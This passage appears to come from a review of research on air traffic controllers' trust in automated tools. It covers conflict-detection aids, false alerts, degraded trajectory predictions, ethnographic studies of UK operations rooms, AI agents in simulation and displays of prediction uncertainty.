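### Experienced controllers with imperfect tools

The participants in those two experiments judged one pair of aircraft at a time, with no other tasks. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified, experienced controllers in a fuller simulation, with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. It simulated Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own headings, altitudes and speeds and be mainly responsible for staying apart. Controllers would manage the overall flow and step in only if two aircraft came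 too close.

In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower workload with it. In the second the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. Expertise evidently does not prevent a faulty tool from impairing detection. But a result for one conflict is a poor guide to the size of that effect, because the conflict's geometry may have made it unusually easy or hard to spot. Free Flight also removes a check that controllers normally have. When they give the clearances themselves, they know where the aircraft are supposed to go and can notice if a display differs from their plan.

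The type of error the tool makes may also matter. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied controllers in a simulation where some aircraft manoeuvred freely. Reliable support helped the controllers detect conflicts better and sooner than they did manually. When the support was imperfect, their performance fell significantly, and they felt more confident about working without the tool than when it was reliable. They tended to do worse with a tool that missed conflicts than with one that gave false alerts, but the difference was marginal.

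Imperfect advice can also be useful on balance. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, 24 participants handled medium or heavy simulated traffic with reliable conflict-resolution advice, unreliable advice and no advice. The unreliable advice differed in how much time it left before a secondary conflict. Overall, the aid improved performance and reduced workload.

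### Taking over when the tool misses a conflict

In the detection experiments, people still decided about every pair of aircraft themselves. A tool that also resolves the conflicts leaves them with less to do until it fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared these two degrees of automation in 204 students, with 102 in each group.

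The students ran a simulated sector for three half-hour sessions, usually with about eight aircraft on the screen. They accepted aircraft into the sector, handed them over at the far side and had to prevent 30 conflicts in all. The sessions also included 18 near misses, pairs of aircraft that came close but kept the required separation.

- With the lower degree of automation, the tool highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same level on converging paths, including the near misses. The student decided which pairs would conflict and resolved those conflicts.
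- With the higher degree, the tool resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

Both tools handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. Nothing on the screen indicated a failure, so the students had to spot those six themselves.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the tool had missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. An airliner at cruising speed flies about 1.6 miles in 12 seconds. The delay matters little for a conflict five minutes away, but it would use up a fifth of the time if a short-term alert came a minute before a loss of separation.

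Trust was nearly one standard deviation higher in the group whose tool resolved conflicts, although both tools missed the same six. The students' trust therefore reflected more than the share of conflicts that the tool handled. They may have been rating how much work the tool saved them, or they may have trusted the other tool less because of the highlighted near misses.

Students' trust ratings did not predict how fast they took over, so the results do not support attributing the slower responses to that higher trust. Practice and attention are at least as plausible as explanations. One group examined converging pairs throughout the 90 minutes, while the other had only six conflicts to resolve by hand and could spend most of the time accepting aircraft and handing them over.

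Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The odds that a student would resolve the next missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75 when they rated their workload one point above their own average, and higher by a factor of 1.36 when they rated their trust one point above their own average. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may have meant that a student had become better at predicting what the tool would do.

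An earlier experiment by the same group used the same higher-degree tool and 102 students from the same university. It found that a rise in trust was followed by slower responses to missed conflicts, especially among students whose trust was already high. The new experiment did not reproduce this, so rising trust is poorly supported as a warning sign for supervisors. High workload has better support in the 2025 data, but the earlier experiment found no effect of workload.

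When a tool only points out pairs of aircraft that may conflict, the controller keeps judging traffic herself, so she has a recent picture of it if the tool misses something. With a tool that resolves conflicts by itself, she has to notice that it missed one before she can resolve it.

### Whether false alerts teach people to ignore true ones

A tool that misses few conflicts usually gives many false alerts. According to the "cry wolf" hypothesis, people who receive so many will eventually ignore true alerts or respond to them late. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review for the FAA, describes a severe case from another industry. For a year before its 2010 disaster, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig operated with a gas alarm inhibited so that false alarms would not disturb the crew at night.

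The best field evidence from air traffic control points against the hypothesis that false alerts teach controllers to ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, give the fuller account of the study of recorded alerts at five American facilities. They used radar tracks from before and after 495 alerts to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path and how quickly. In this version of the analysis, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58%. If the hypothesis were correct, the facilities with the most false alerts should have had the most unanswered true alerts or the slowest responses.

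Controllers at those facilities left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they neglected true alerts or responded to them later. Losses of separation were also not associated with a facility's false alert rate.

Separating true alerts from false ones was essential, as an invented example shows. Suppose that controllers everywhere respond to 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones. They would leave 27% of all alerts unanswered at a facility where 28% of alerts are false, and 45% at a facility where 58% are false. Someone who looked only at these totals would think that controllers at the second facility had stopped paying attention to alerts, although they respond to true alerts at the same rate as controllers at the first.

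The study included only about 270 true alerts, an average of about 54 per facility. If controllers responded to 90% of true alerts at one facility and 80% at another, samples of that size could easily be too small to show a reliable difference. The facilities may also have differed in traffic, procedures or staffing in ways that hid an effect.

Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came. They were finding conflicts by watching the traffic and using the alerts as a backup, which helps to explain why false alerts did so little harm. But when a controller had already solved the problem, it is unclear whether she would otherwise have heeded the alert. Controllers depended more on the system to warn them of conflicts that were hard to visualise, yet they were less inclined to act on those alerts. Wickens and colleagues suggest modifying the system to deal with these conflicts,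 though they see no need for substantial changes to the alert algorithms in general.

*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of en route conflict alerts were nuisances, as were 91% of en route warnings that an aircraft was too low. The estimate relies partly on how often controllers responded, so it could count ignored true alerts as nuisances. It therefore cannot reveal a cry wolf effect, in which controllers learn from frequent nuisance alerts to ignore true ones.

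### What the laboratory adds

Laboratory experiments can, in principle, change only the false alert rate. Wickens and Colcombe compared two groups of 12 student pilots, who used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a small traffic display for conflicts with their own aircraft. One group's alerting system made equal numbers of false alerts and misses, while the other group's made four false alerts for every miss.

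The students who received more false alerts took about a second longer to respond in some conditions, which is a mild cry wolf effect. But they were far better at telling conflicts from safe traffic, with a sensitivity score of 3.38 compared with 1.89 for the other group. If they had no bias towards either answer, those scores would correspond to about 95% and 83% correct. They also steered more accurately, apparently because they could ignore the traffic display until the system gave an alert.

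Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the gain. They think part of it came from the slower responses, because the conflicts had longer to develop before the students answered. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

The experiment tested the hypothesis only under mild conditions, because most of its alerts were true. About 78% were true in the group with equal errors and about 70% in the other group, compared with the 55% that Wickens and colleagues found in American control rooms. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the effect might grow when fewer than half of the alerts are true, which can easily happen because real conflicts are rare.

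The laboratory and control-room results agree fairly well within the range they cover. More false alerts may cause small delays, but neither set of results shows people widely ignoring true ones. Controllers may cope even better than the students because they can often see why a false alert occurred. Ruskin and colleagues compare this with a smoke detector set off by burnt toast, which people call a false alarm because there is no fire, even though the detector has worked correctly. Similarly, if a short-term alert projects a climbing aircraft straight through another's level, but the controller knows the aircraft will stop below that level, she can dismiss the alert without concluding that the next one will be wrong.

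Neither source covers a case like the West African centre, where almost every short-term alert was false, so the American results offer no reassurance about such a system. A controller there might go many months without seeing a true alert. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* also raises the possibility that false conflict alerts make controllers distrust other alarms with the same sound, such as the warning that an aircraft is too low.

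### Whether more reliable tools cause costlier errors

Each failure of a more reliable tool probably does more harm. In the 2022 experiment, advice from the 95% aid affected choices more than advice from the 75% aid. Griffiths and colleagues point to a similar pattern in a meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and others, which found that tools that take over more of the work improve routine performance but leave people worse at coping when the tools fail. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. However, the effect concerns how much of the work a tool does, which can vary independently of its reliability.

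A more reliable aid can cause fewer errors overall even if each piece of wrong advice does more harm, because it is wrong less often. In 1,000 cases, an aid that is 75% reliable gives wrong advice 250 times, and one that is 95% reliable does so 50 times. If wrong advice from the 75% aid lowered controllers' accuracy by 10 percentage points, it would cause 25 extra errors. Wrong advice from the 95% aid would have to lower accuracy by 50 points to cause as many. In the 2021 experiment, wrong advice from a 90% reliable aid lowered accuracy by 16 points.

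Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined 12 studies for the FAA, covering a wider range of tasks. They also found that the more reliable an aid was, the better people did compared with those without one. Below a break-even point of about 65% reliability, an aid was likely to make people's performance worse. This estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

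The 2021 results would put the break-even point higher. Correct advice added 5 points of accuracy and wrong advice took away 16, so the two would balance when:

reliability × 5 = (1 − reliability) × 16

That puts the break-even point at 76%. But the calculation assumes that people would give a 76% aid as much weight as a 90% one, and the 2022 experiment suggests they would give it less. Its errors would then do less harm to performance, so the true break-even point could be lower.

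It is hard to tell whether a real tool passes such a test. Rein and colleagues studied whether the FAA's conflict probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead and displays its warnings to the planner, was accurate enough to show to the tactical controller as well. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts. When the researchers counted a large set of safe aircraft pairs that the probe had correctly left unflagged, its reliability was above 72%. Without those pairs, it was below 39%. Whether the probe was accurate enough therefore depended on whether pairs that no controller would have worried about should count.

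Some evidence suggests that people can use an aid without becoming worse at noticing its failures. In an experiment that the FAA published in 1989, people monitored simulated traffic with a computer that pointed out possible conflicts but occasionally missed one. The results did not support the researchers' prediction that these people would be less alert, and worse at detecting the missed conflicts, than people without the aid. This contradicts Metzger and Parasuraman's result, perhaps because the studies differed in how demanding the rest of the task was or how often the aid failed.

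These experiments don't show what happens when failures are very rare. The students in the 2021 experiment saw a wrong answer every ten trials, and the 2025 tools missed one conflict in five, so participants were regularly reminded to keep checking. A controller might work with a tool for months before it misses a conflict that she has also overlooked. A centre may also use a more reliable tool to justify assigning more traffic to each controller. The tool would then fail less often, but when it did, the controller would have more aircraft to monitor and less time to notice the missed conflict.

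## How trust forms in controller simulations and in the control room

Most of the experiments so far treated a tool's advice as simply right or wrong. Trajectory predictions are usually wrong by some amount, and a controller may still be able to use a poor one if she knows roughly how large its error is. In January 2013, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tested this by giving controllers deliberately degraded predictions. *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Air Traffic Controller Performance*, by Mercer, Bienert and colleagues, reports the results.

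### Deliberately worse predictions

Four retired controllers, each with 22 to 25 years' experience, worked in two pairs that handled the same simulated traffic separately. In each pair, one controller handled a high-altitude sector and the other handled the low-altitude sector that came next on the way to Atlanta. None of them knew the airspace, so they trained for two days first.

Each arrival was scheduled to cross the meter fix, a point northwest of Atlanta, at a set time. The controllers had to deliver it within 20 seconds of that time and keep it apart from other arrivals and from aircraft crossing the sector. The display showed each aircraft's predicted delay, the time it still had to lose to arrive on schedule. The controllers also had a conflict probe, a what-if probe and software that suggested a new route, level or speed on request. All these tools used the same trajectory predictions,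 which depended on a wind forecast and a model of aircraft performance.

The researchers made the wind forecast perfect in some runs and typically wrong by 10, 20 or 30 knots in others, with 10 knots representing an ordinary forecast. They also introduced aircraft performance errors by changing the distance aircraft needed to climb or descend without updating the software. In their example, the software predicts that an aircraft at 35,000 feet will start descending 100 miles before the meter fix, which it must cross at 12,000 feet. With the smaller performance errors, about two-thirds of such aircraft would start within 5 miles of that point. With the larger ones, two-thirds would start within 12.5 miles of it, most of the rest would be 25 miles early or late, and a few would be off by 31 miles. An aircraft that descended steadily from 125 miles before the fix would be 4,600 feet below its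 predicted height at the 100-mile point.

In the first 12 runs, each lasting 55 minutes, the controllers worked with six combinations of these errors, which gradually got worse. They delivered 97% of aircraft (578 of 598) within 25 seconds of schedule, and at least 94% under every combination. Average path length stayed at about 204 miles, and average workload ratings between 2.2 and 2.4 on a six-point scale. In two later runs with 40-knot wind errors, every aircraft arrived on time.

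The researchers also wanted to know when controllers would find the errors unacceptable, but they asked only after every second run and got too few answers for a proper comparison. The controllers called operations safe and manageable each time, except that one controller rated a run with large errors of both kinds unsafe and unmanageable. That run also introduced a new and more difficult traffic pattern, so the prediction errors may not have been the reason.

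Even flawed predictions seemed useful. In two runs with a basic set of tools, similar to what American controllers had at the time, 87% of aircraft arrived on time and workload averaged 3.3, compared with 2.6 or 2.7 with better tools. Adding one function, which recalculated the predicted delay as soon as a controller typed in a new speed, appeared to help about as much as adding the full set of tools. Each set had only two runs, so this ranking is tentative.

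### Why the aircraft still arrived on time

Errors in predicted arrival times shrink as an aircraft gets closer. Suppose an aircraft flies at 400 knots through the air with an 80-knot tailwind, but the forecast tailwind is 100 knots. The software predicts its arrival at the meter fix a minute too early from 200 miles away, 30 seconds too early from 100 miles and 15 seconds too early from 50. Even if the forecast is 40 knots too high, the error falls from nearly two minutes at 200 miles to 29 seconds at 50. A controller who saves a small speed change for the end can therefore meet a 25-second target even when the first prediction was off by much more than that.

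The wind error also stayed the same throughout each run. If every aircraft's predicted delay is a minute too long, a controller can notice this after a few arrivals and subtract a minute from the rest. Mercer and colleagues think the controllers learned to compensate this way, and hope more data will confirm that automation "does not have to be perfect, just predictable".

But real winds change, and a learned correction can then make the error worse. If the forecast tailwind in the example became 20 knots too weak instead of 20 knots too strong, the predicted delay at 200 miles would be 65 seconds too short. A controller who still subtracted a minute would be off by more than two minutes. Errors in aircraft performance are harder to learn because they differ from one aircraft to the next.

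Practice may also have hidden some of the harm. The controllers met the smallest errors first and the largest last, after about nine more hours of working the unfamiliar sectors. If their growing skill made up for the worsening predictions, their performance would appear unchanged.

The schedule also left room for error. It put two minutes between arrivals, which is ten miles at 300 knots. If one aircraft reached the meter fix 25 seconds late and the next 25 seconds early, they would still be almost six miles apart. The researchers tried a tighter schedule in one run, but it also reduced the delays, which may have made the work easier.

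Separation seems to have suffered more than punctuality. The researchers counted a loss of separation when two aircraft were within five miles and 800 feet of each other for more than 12 seconds. Five occurred in 23 runs, all in the seven runs that combined large performance errors with 30-knot wind errors. Mercer and colleagues suggest that controllers may have given so much attention to correcting the tools' figures that they missed or misjudged a neighbouring aircraft. Three of the five cases involved an arrival and an aircraft that was crossing the sector and was not part of the arrival schedule. The performance errors may also have contributed directly, since a probe that is wrong about an arrival's height by thousands of feet can easily miss a conflict with crossing traffic.

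There is little evidence for either explanation. Two of the five cases involved the same controller and the same two aircraft, in repeats of one traffic pattern. All five occurred in the two harder traffic patterns, and none in the runs with 40-knot wind errors, where the predictions were even worse. Bienert, Prevôt and colleagues nevertheless conclude in a case study that prediction errors affected safety, while punctuality and workload depended on how difficult the traffic was.

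### Opposite errors and different responses

Wind errors of the same size had different effects depending on whether the forecast tailwind was too strong or too weak. Mercer and colleagues compared two similar traffic patterns, one where an overstated tailwind made delays look longer than they were and one where an understated tailwind made them look shorter. When delays were overstated, the median arrival flew about six miles further and the controllers' median workload rating was 2.5, compared with 2 when delays were understated.

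*Differing Air Traffic Controller Responses to Similar Trajectory Prediction Errors* examines this in the same simulation, using forecasts that were 20 knots too strong or too weak. It uses an interrupted time-series analysis, which tracks whether behaviour shifts when conditions change. As the title indicates, controllers did not respond symmetrically to the two errors. If they had simply acted on the displayed figures, their clearances should have differed by similar amounts in opposite directions.

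One plausible reason is that a controller can delay an aircraft further but cannot easily recover time it has already lost. The researchers designed the traffic so that controllers could absorb delays of up to two minutes mostly by slowing aircraft, while longer delays would require turns. If an aircraft needs to lose two minutes and the display shows three, the controller may turn it off its route and add miles that she cannot remove. If the display shows one minute, she can slow the aircraft a little, then slow it more as the displayed delay grows. But the two traffic patterns differed in other ways, and at each level of error the controllers worked the pattern with overstated delays first, so practice may also have contributed.

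### Trust and reliance in the same runs

The two high-altitude controllers used the same doubtful predictions differently. Both used the what-if probe to design a route that would delay the aircraft by the right amount. One then cleared the aircraft to fly that route, while the other usually gave headings that roughly followed it, so less depended on the prediction.

The first controller's team delivered 99% of aircraft on time with an average workload of 1.9, and the second's delivered 94% with a workload of 2.7. With only two teams, the difference could easily come from the people rather than the method. But caution did have a drawback, because the software could not predict how long an aircraft would stay on a heading. A controller who distrusts a predictor may therefore make its predictions worse, and Mercer and colleagues warn that this way of working could weaken the tool's conflict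 detection.

For the first 12 runs, Hunt measured trust with the trust questionnaire and reliance by the gap between the speed the tool suggested and the speed the controller gave. The table shows these results alongside the losses of separation from all 23 runs.

| Wind error | Performance error | Speed changes related to displayed delay | Favourable trust ratings stood out | Losses of separation |
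|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No | No | 0 |
| 10 knots | Small | No | No | 0 |
| 20 knots | Small | Yes | No | 0 |
| 30 knots | Small | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 10 knots | Large | No | No | 0 |
| 30 knots | Large | No | No | 5 |

The bottom row shows no reaction in trust or reliance, although all the losses of separation happened under that combination. If trust and reliance had followed accuracy, the reaction should have been strongest there. Hunt suggests that the controllers adjusted how they worked after the first disturbance, and that this protected their trust from later ones. The controllers may also have been unable to tell that the predictions had become worse, since the aircraft were still arriving on time.

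The statistics are too weak to show which of these explanations is right. The degrees of freedom for the favourable ratings fit 15 people, which suggests the analysis counted three controllers' answers to five questionnaire items as answers from 15 different people. Hunt also left out three cases in which a controller's speed differed from the advice by more than 15%, although these were the plainest disagreements with the tool. Hunt reads the link between speed changes and displayed delay as closer attention to the tool, but controllers may have altered the advice more when the delay was long because they doubted it.

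The controller who gave up on the speed suggestions said they fluctuated even in the runs without added errors. Hunt calls the controller's decision disuse, caused by a mistaken first opinion of the tool. But the complaint may have been partly justified, because in every run the simulated aircraft could drift up to ten knots from their target speed in a descent before correcting.

### Sixteen weeks with automated tools

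The NASA controllers had a week to learn their tools. In a 2016 article in The Conversation, a human factors researcher described following student controllers through a 16-week course on a desktop simulator. Their tools included automated conflict detection and text messages to pilots in place of radio calls. The students answered trust questionnaires on the first day, at an exam in week nine and at the final exam. A questionnaire about the air traffic management system as a whole was especially good at detecting changes.

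The students' trust rose overall, though by different amounts. At the final exam, some of the more trusting students were less aware of what was happening in heavy simulated traffic than their classmates. More trusting students were also less likely to override the automation, for example by moving aircraft that the conflict detection tool classified as far enough apart. Neither pattern was clear before the final exam.

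The researcher regards leaving those aircraft alone as appropriate reliance and suggests that complacency may have caused the poorer awareness. A habit of not checking the tool could have produced both, because a student who doesn't check will rightly leave safe aircraft alone when the tool is correct but miss the conflict when it is wrong.

Rising trust does not show that the students became better calibrated, and the article doesn't give the tools' reliability or the number of students. They may have trusted the tools more because they had seen them work, learned to use them, or become more confident in general. Simulators can also make a predictor look more accurate than it would be in real traffic. If the same performance model both flies the simulated aircraft and predicts their paths, students won't see the climb errors that working controllers see.

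Related studies suggest that trust depends partly on the person. A research group at California State University, Long Beach, reports that student controllers with greater emotional stability trusted automation more. In another of its studies, participants who had taken a course on trusting automated tools reported lower workload, but also lower awareness of the traffic, when all the aircraft were compatible with the tools.

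### Trust contours in UK operations rooms

Working controllers use the same tools for years and learn some of what they know about them from one another. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied this ethnographically for Project Bluebird. They observed two UK operations rooms and the simulator training of new controllers, and held discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The tools they studied were existing ones, such as conflict detection, not AI agents.

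Procter and Rouncefield argue that controllers learn in which situations a tool is dependable and in which it is not, rather than settling on a single level of trust. The researchers call the boundaries between these situations "trust contours". A controller might accept a tool's forecasts for level traffic, check them for a fast climb and largely ignore them when aircraft are weaving around storms. This is close to what Lee and See call specificity, except that controllers keep revising the boundaries as they work.

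One controller thought about 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but was cautious in particular places where they remembered having "been caught out here before". Another described being overloaded with possible conflicts whenever an aircraft needed to climb, and thought at least half were not real. Controllers had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts".

These figures are beliefs, which the study did not compare with the tools' records. They also measure different things, so both could be true of the same tool. When real conflicts are rare, a tool can be right about most pairs of aircraft even though half of its alerts are false.

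According to Procter and Rouncefield, controllers learn from their own experience and from colleagues' accounts when they can trust a tool. Training, knowledge of how the tool works and cross-checks against other information can also help. Because these sources fail in different ways, they are more useful together than alone.

Controllers often see too few cases to learn how reliable the tool is in each kind of situation. Suppose a controller has seen 20 predictions for descending turboprops where the outcome was clear, and one prediction was wrong. Her best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The tool might almost never fail with these aircraft, or it might fail one time in four.

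Knowing how a tool works can fill such gaps, because that knowledge applies to situations the controller has not met. If she knows that an alert predicts aircraft positions from radar tracks alone, she can expect it to be wrong about an aircraft that is about to level off, even on her first day using it. This knowledge is harder to get for a neural network, whose errors may not follow any rule she could learn. A cross-check, such as asking the pilot about the rate of climb, gives her evidence about the current prediction, provided the two sources don't share an error.

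### Whether shared experience corrects mistakes or spreads them

Controllers in Britain work in watches, groups that follow the same shift pattern and include supervisors, assistants and engineers. One controller told Procter and Rouncefield that colleagues readily share tips about the tools and constantly develop their technique, partly by watching how others use them. The researchers consider this informal exchange as important as formal training.

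Pooling experience can help when evidence is sparse. If ten controllers have each seen 20 descents, and the tool was wrong about ten of the 200, the confidence interval for the error rate narrows to between about 2% and 9%. This holds only if the controllers report everything they saw, but people are more likely to tell a colleague about a failure than about a forecast that came true. If the ten controllers mention every error but only one success in ten, a newcomer will hear about 10 failures and 19 successes. She will think the tool is right 66% of the time, when the true figure is 95%.

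If five people describe the same incident over several weeks, listeners may think there were five incidents. Controllers who share their experiences can also give one another too much confidence in a tool if nobody on the watch has yet met the kind of traffic in which it fails. Because members of a watch learn to trust one another's controlling, they may accept a skilled colleague's opinion of the software even if it rests on one or two cases.

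Differences between watches suggest that local custom influences how controllers use their tools. A controller told Procter and Rouncefield that watches have always interpreted information and used equipment in slightly different ways, though with the same goal. Procter and Rouncefield also note that the sociologist Diane Vaughan found distinctive cultures among American controllers. If two watches handle similar traffic and disagree about how often the same tool is right, at least one is wrong. But they could also agree about its reliability and still use it differently because one prefers larger margins.

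Procter and Rouncefield point out that air traffic control is safe although its tools are not dependable in all circumstances, and they credit controllers' ability to recognise when a tool is wrong. That ability is probably part of the explanation. But controllers could misjudge a tool's reliability for years without an accident, because they also leave buffers, a second controller looks for mistakes and a short-term alert gives a last warning. Observation shows how controllers decide whether to believe a tool, which a laboratory study with made-up advice cannot, but it does not show how often they decide correctly. To find out, a centre could ask each watch how reliable a tool is for several kinds of traffic and compare the answers with recorded flights.

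### Judging an agent as a colleague

*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) studies the kinds of trust in air traffic control to lay a foundation for working out what controllers would need in order to trust AI agents. Controllers seem to judge such agents partly by the standards they apply to one another. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two Project Bluebird agents run a simulated sector. The agents were Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which optimises the plans of several aircraft together.

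The controllers often thought the agents fell short of good controlling. For example, they could not understand why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. This was unnecessary work, though nobody suggested it was dangerous. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may understand an agent and see that it is safe, but still not trust it because its methods don't meet their standards.

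Repeated failures had a cumulative effect. When an agent again failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, one controller described building up "a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards it". This resembles the students' falling estimates after successive errors in the ship experiments, though here the controller had to identify the error by professional judgement because the screen showed no answer to confirm it. These findings are preliminary and come from people who watched without being responsible for the traffic, so they do not show whether the same controllers would accept the agents' clearances at work.

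### Losing the skill to judge a tool

All these ways of forming trust depend on controllers being able to judge traffic for themselves, a skill they might gradually lose if they only supervised automation. Controllers do not yet work this way. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that operational tools flag conflicts and predict paths but leave the choice of action to the controller, and it describes automated decisions as still distant.

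Skill loss would affect controllers' trust in the tool as well as their ability to take over from it. A controller who rarely works out a crossing herself has no answer to compare with the tool's, so she may stop noticing its errors. She would then trust the tool mainly because she had not seen it fail. She would also have less first-hand experience to pass on, and newcomers would learn from colleagues who had mostly watched the tool.

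IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, makes a related point about tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Its provisional policy opposes licences that allow controllers to provide a service based solely on automation. The federation has an interest in protecting its members' role, but its argument about practice does not depend on this interest.

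The evidence that controllers lose skill when they supervise automation is indirect. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students whose tool resolved conflicts took 12 seconds longer to deal with those it missed, but the sessions lasted only 90 minutes in total and the students had no professional skill to lose. None of these studies followed experienced controllers through months of supervising automation to measure how much skill they lost.

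The skills most at risk are probably those needed for rare conflicts that an agent usually resolves. Suppose a difficult kind of conflict arises once in ten shifts, and an agent resolves 95% of such cases without help. A controller would resolve one by hand about every 200 shifts, or roughly once a year, and it would probably be one that was too hard for the agent. Regular simulator sessions or shifts without the agent could provide more practice, but those shifts would lose some of the extra capacity the agent was meant to provide.

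## Whether uncertainty displays and explanations improve calibration

Skill and experience take months to build, so designers have also looked for ways to help controllers judge a prediction as they use it. A display can show how uncertain a forecast is or explain the reasons for its advice. Designers can also make the advice resemble what the controller would have done. Any of these might bring controllers' trust closer to the tool's actual reliability, or might only make the tool more pleasant to use. Most trials have measured something closer to the second effect.

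### Displays of uncertainty

A radar screen can show an aircraft's predicted position a few minutes ahead without showing how far off that prediction might be. *Visualization of uncertainty for Air Traffic Controllers* points out that controllers have to mentally allow for the error. People are often overconfident when they predict uncertain paths, such as a hurricane's, according to *Effect of Visualization Training on Uncertain Spatial Trajectory Predictions* (Pugh, Wickens and colleagues, 2018). If the screen drew a narrow band around a cruising aircraft's forecast and a wide one around a descending aircraft's, a controller could see that the descending aircraft needed more checking. The bands could come from a probabilistic predictor's prediction intervals.

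*The display of uncertainty information on the working position* (Schaefer, Gizdavu and Nicholls, 2004) describes work for EUROCONTROL that added "uncertainty bubbles" to two displays, one of aircraft's vertical paths and one of medium-term conflicts. The bubbles showed the range of each prediction as well as its average. The experiments looked at usability and workload, so they cannot show whether controllers' expectations became more accurate.

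Nöhren and colleagues built a more elaborate version for their conflict detector. The software repeats each prediction many times with varied inputs and counts how often the protected zones around two aircraft overlap. It colours the area on the map red if the probability of a conflict is above 90%, orange between 40% and 90%, and green below 40%. Ten people from the German Aerospace Center tried it in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. Two had qualified as controllers, and one of them was still working as a controller. The participants gave the maps an average of 8.9 out of 10, the highest score of the 13 items.

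They also mostly rated the realism of the calculations 7 or higher, although they had no record of real outcomes to compare them with. Nöhren and colleagues say these ratings probably reflect general trust in the tool and do not confirm its precision. They apparently placed some trust in the map because it looked good, before anyone had measured how often it was right.

The colours could also mislead a controller. In the earlier example of a turn behind another aircraft, a 15-degree turn made a minute late using the less accurate predictor had a 38% chance of ending in a loss of separation. A risk of that size would appear in green. The map also took more than ten seconds to update, during which an airliner flies well over a mile.

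In *Designing Explanations for AI-driven Trajectory Predictions*, Tuor describes a prototype that draws fields of probability around AI forecasts, and a plan to test how it affects controllers' trust, satisfaction, performance and adoption. Higher trust would not by itself show better calibration, so the test would also need to compare how accurate controllers expect the forecasts to be with how accurate they have been.

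### A controlled test with arriving aircraft

*Arrival Management Support in the Presence of Prediction Uncertainty* (Tielrooij, 2022) compared people's decisions with and without an uncertainty display. Participants planned landing times, as a sequence manager does at a busy airport. The display was a timeline that showed each aircraft as a block covering the fixed interval it would occupy the runway after its predicted arrival. If two blocks overlapped, they stacked up above a line marking the runway's capacity, and the planner had to move one of the aircraft.

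When arrival times are uncertain, each block spreads out. Its height at any time t is:

expected occupancy at t = chance that the aircraft arrives between t − s and t

Here s is the required spacing. The display adds up the expected occupancy of all the aircraft.

Suppose that two aircraft need 200 seconds between them and the software predicts that they will arrive 100 seconds apart. If the display leaves out uncertainty, the stack is two blocks high, twice the capacity. If each arrival time has an independent error with a standard deviation of 50 seconds, the stack peaks at about 1.7, and there is a 92% chance that the aircraft will arrive too close together. If the standard deviation is 200 seconds, that chance is still 49%, but the stack peaks at only 0.74, below the capacity line, so showing the uncertainty correctly makes the problem hard to see.

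In Tielrooij's first experiment, 16 staff, students and former students from an aerospace faculty planned simulated arrivals up to two hours ahead, at 30 times normal speed. Each did four of the eight measured runs with the uncertainty display. Half of the runs also had a delay indicator, which showed how long the runway would need to absorb the excess aircraft.

Without the delay indicator, participants who could see the uncertainty made fewer unnecessary changes to the schedule but left aircraft closer together than the rules of the task allowed. With the indicator, neither difference was significant. The uncertainty display raised workload with or without the indicator, and several participants said the display made overlaps harder to recognise.

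Tielrooij also examined which aircraft people chose to move, which is the closest thing to a test of calibration. Someone who uses the displayed uncertainty should treat an aircraft with a well-known arrival time differently from one whose predicted arrival could be wrong by several minutes, perhaps by waiting longer to move the second. But the aircraft people moved had practically the same uncertainty whether or not the display showed it. Six participants deliberately left room for later corrections but did not use the displayed uncertainty to decide how much. When traffic was heavy, four participants spaced the aircraft symbols evenly.

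These participants were not controllers, the pace was artificial, and uncertainty varied gradually between aircraft, so few aircraft stood out as especially uncertain. Still, a second experiment with the same time line and another with a display for several runways also found no advantage in showing uncertainty. Tielrooij's explanation is that planners normally need to picture how the traffic will develop, but planners who see uncertainty have the harder task of picturing the ways it could develop and how likely each one is, which the display did not do for them.

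The thesis also proposes a simpler figure, the "stable sequence horizon", within which aircraft are unlikely to change places in the landing order. The software would process the probabilities and show the planner whether it is too early to decide. An en route version might show a controller how long she could wait before having to stop a climb.

Controllers might also respond to a displayed range by leaving too much room, because they could allow for the same error twice, once through the display and once through their own buffer. In the turning example, the more accurate predictor's 95% interval reaches 2.9 miles either side of the predicted distance. A 16-degree turn keeps the whole interval above the five-mile minimum, but a controller who adds her usual buffer of, say, two miles would need 20 degrees. Tielrooij's participants left too little room instead, so the effect of a range on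 margins probably depends on how the display draws it.

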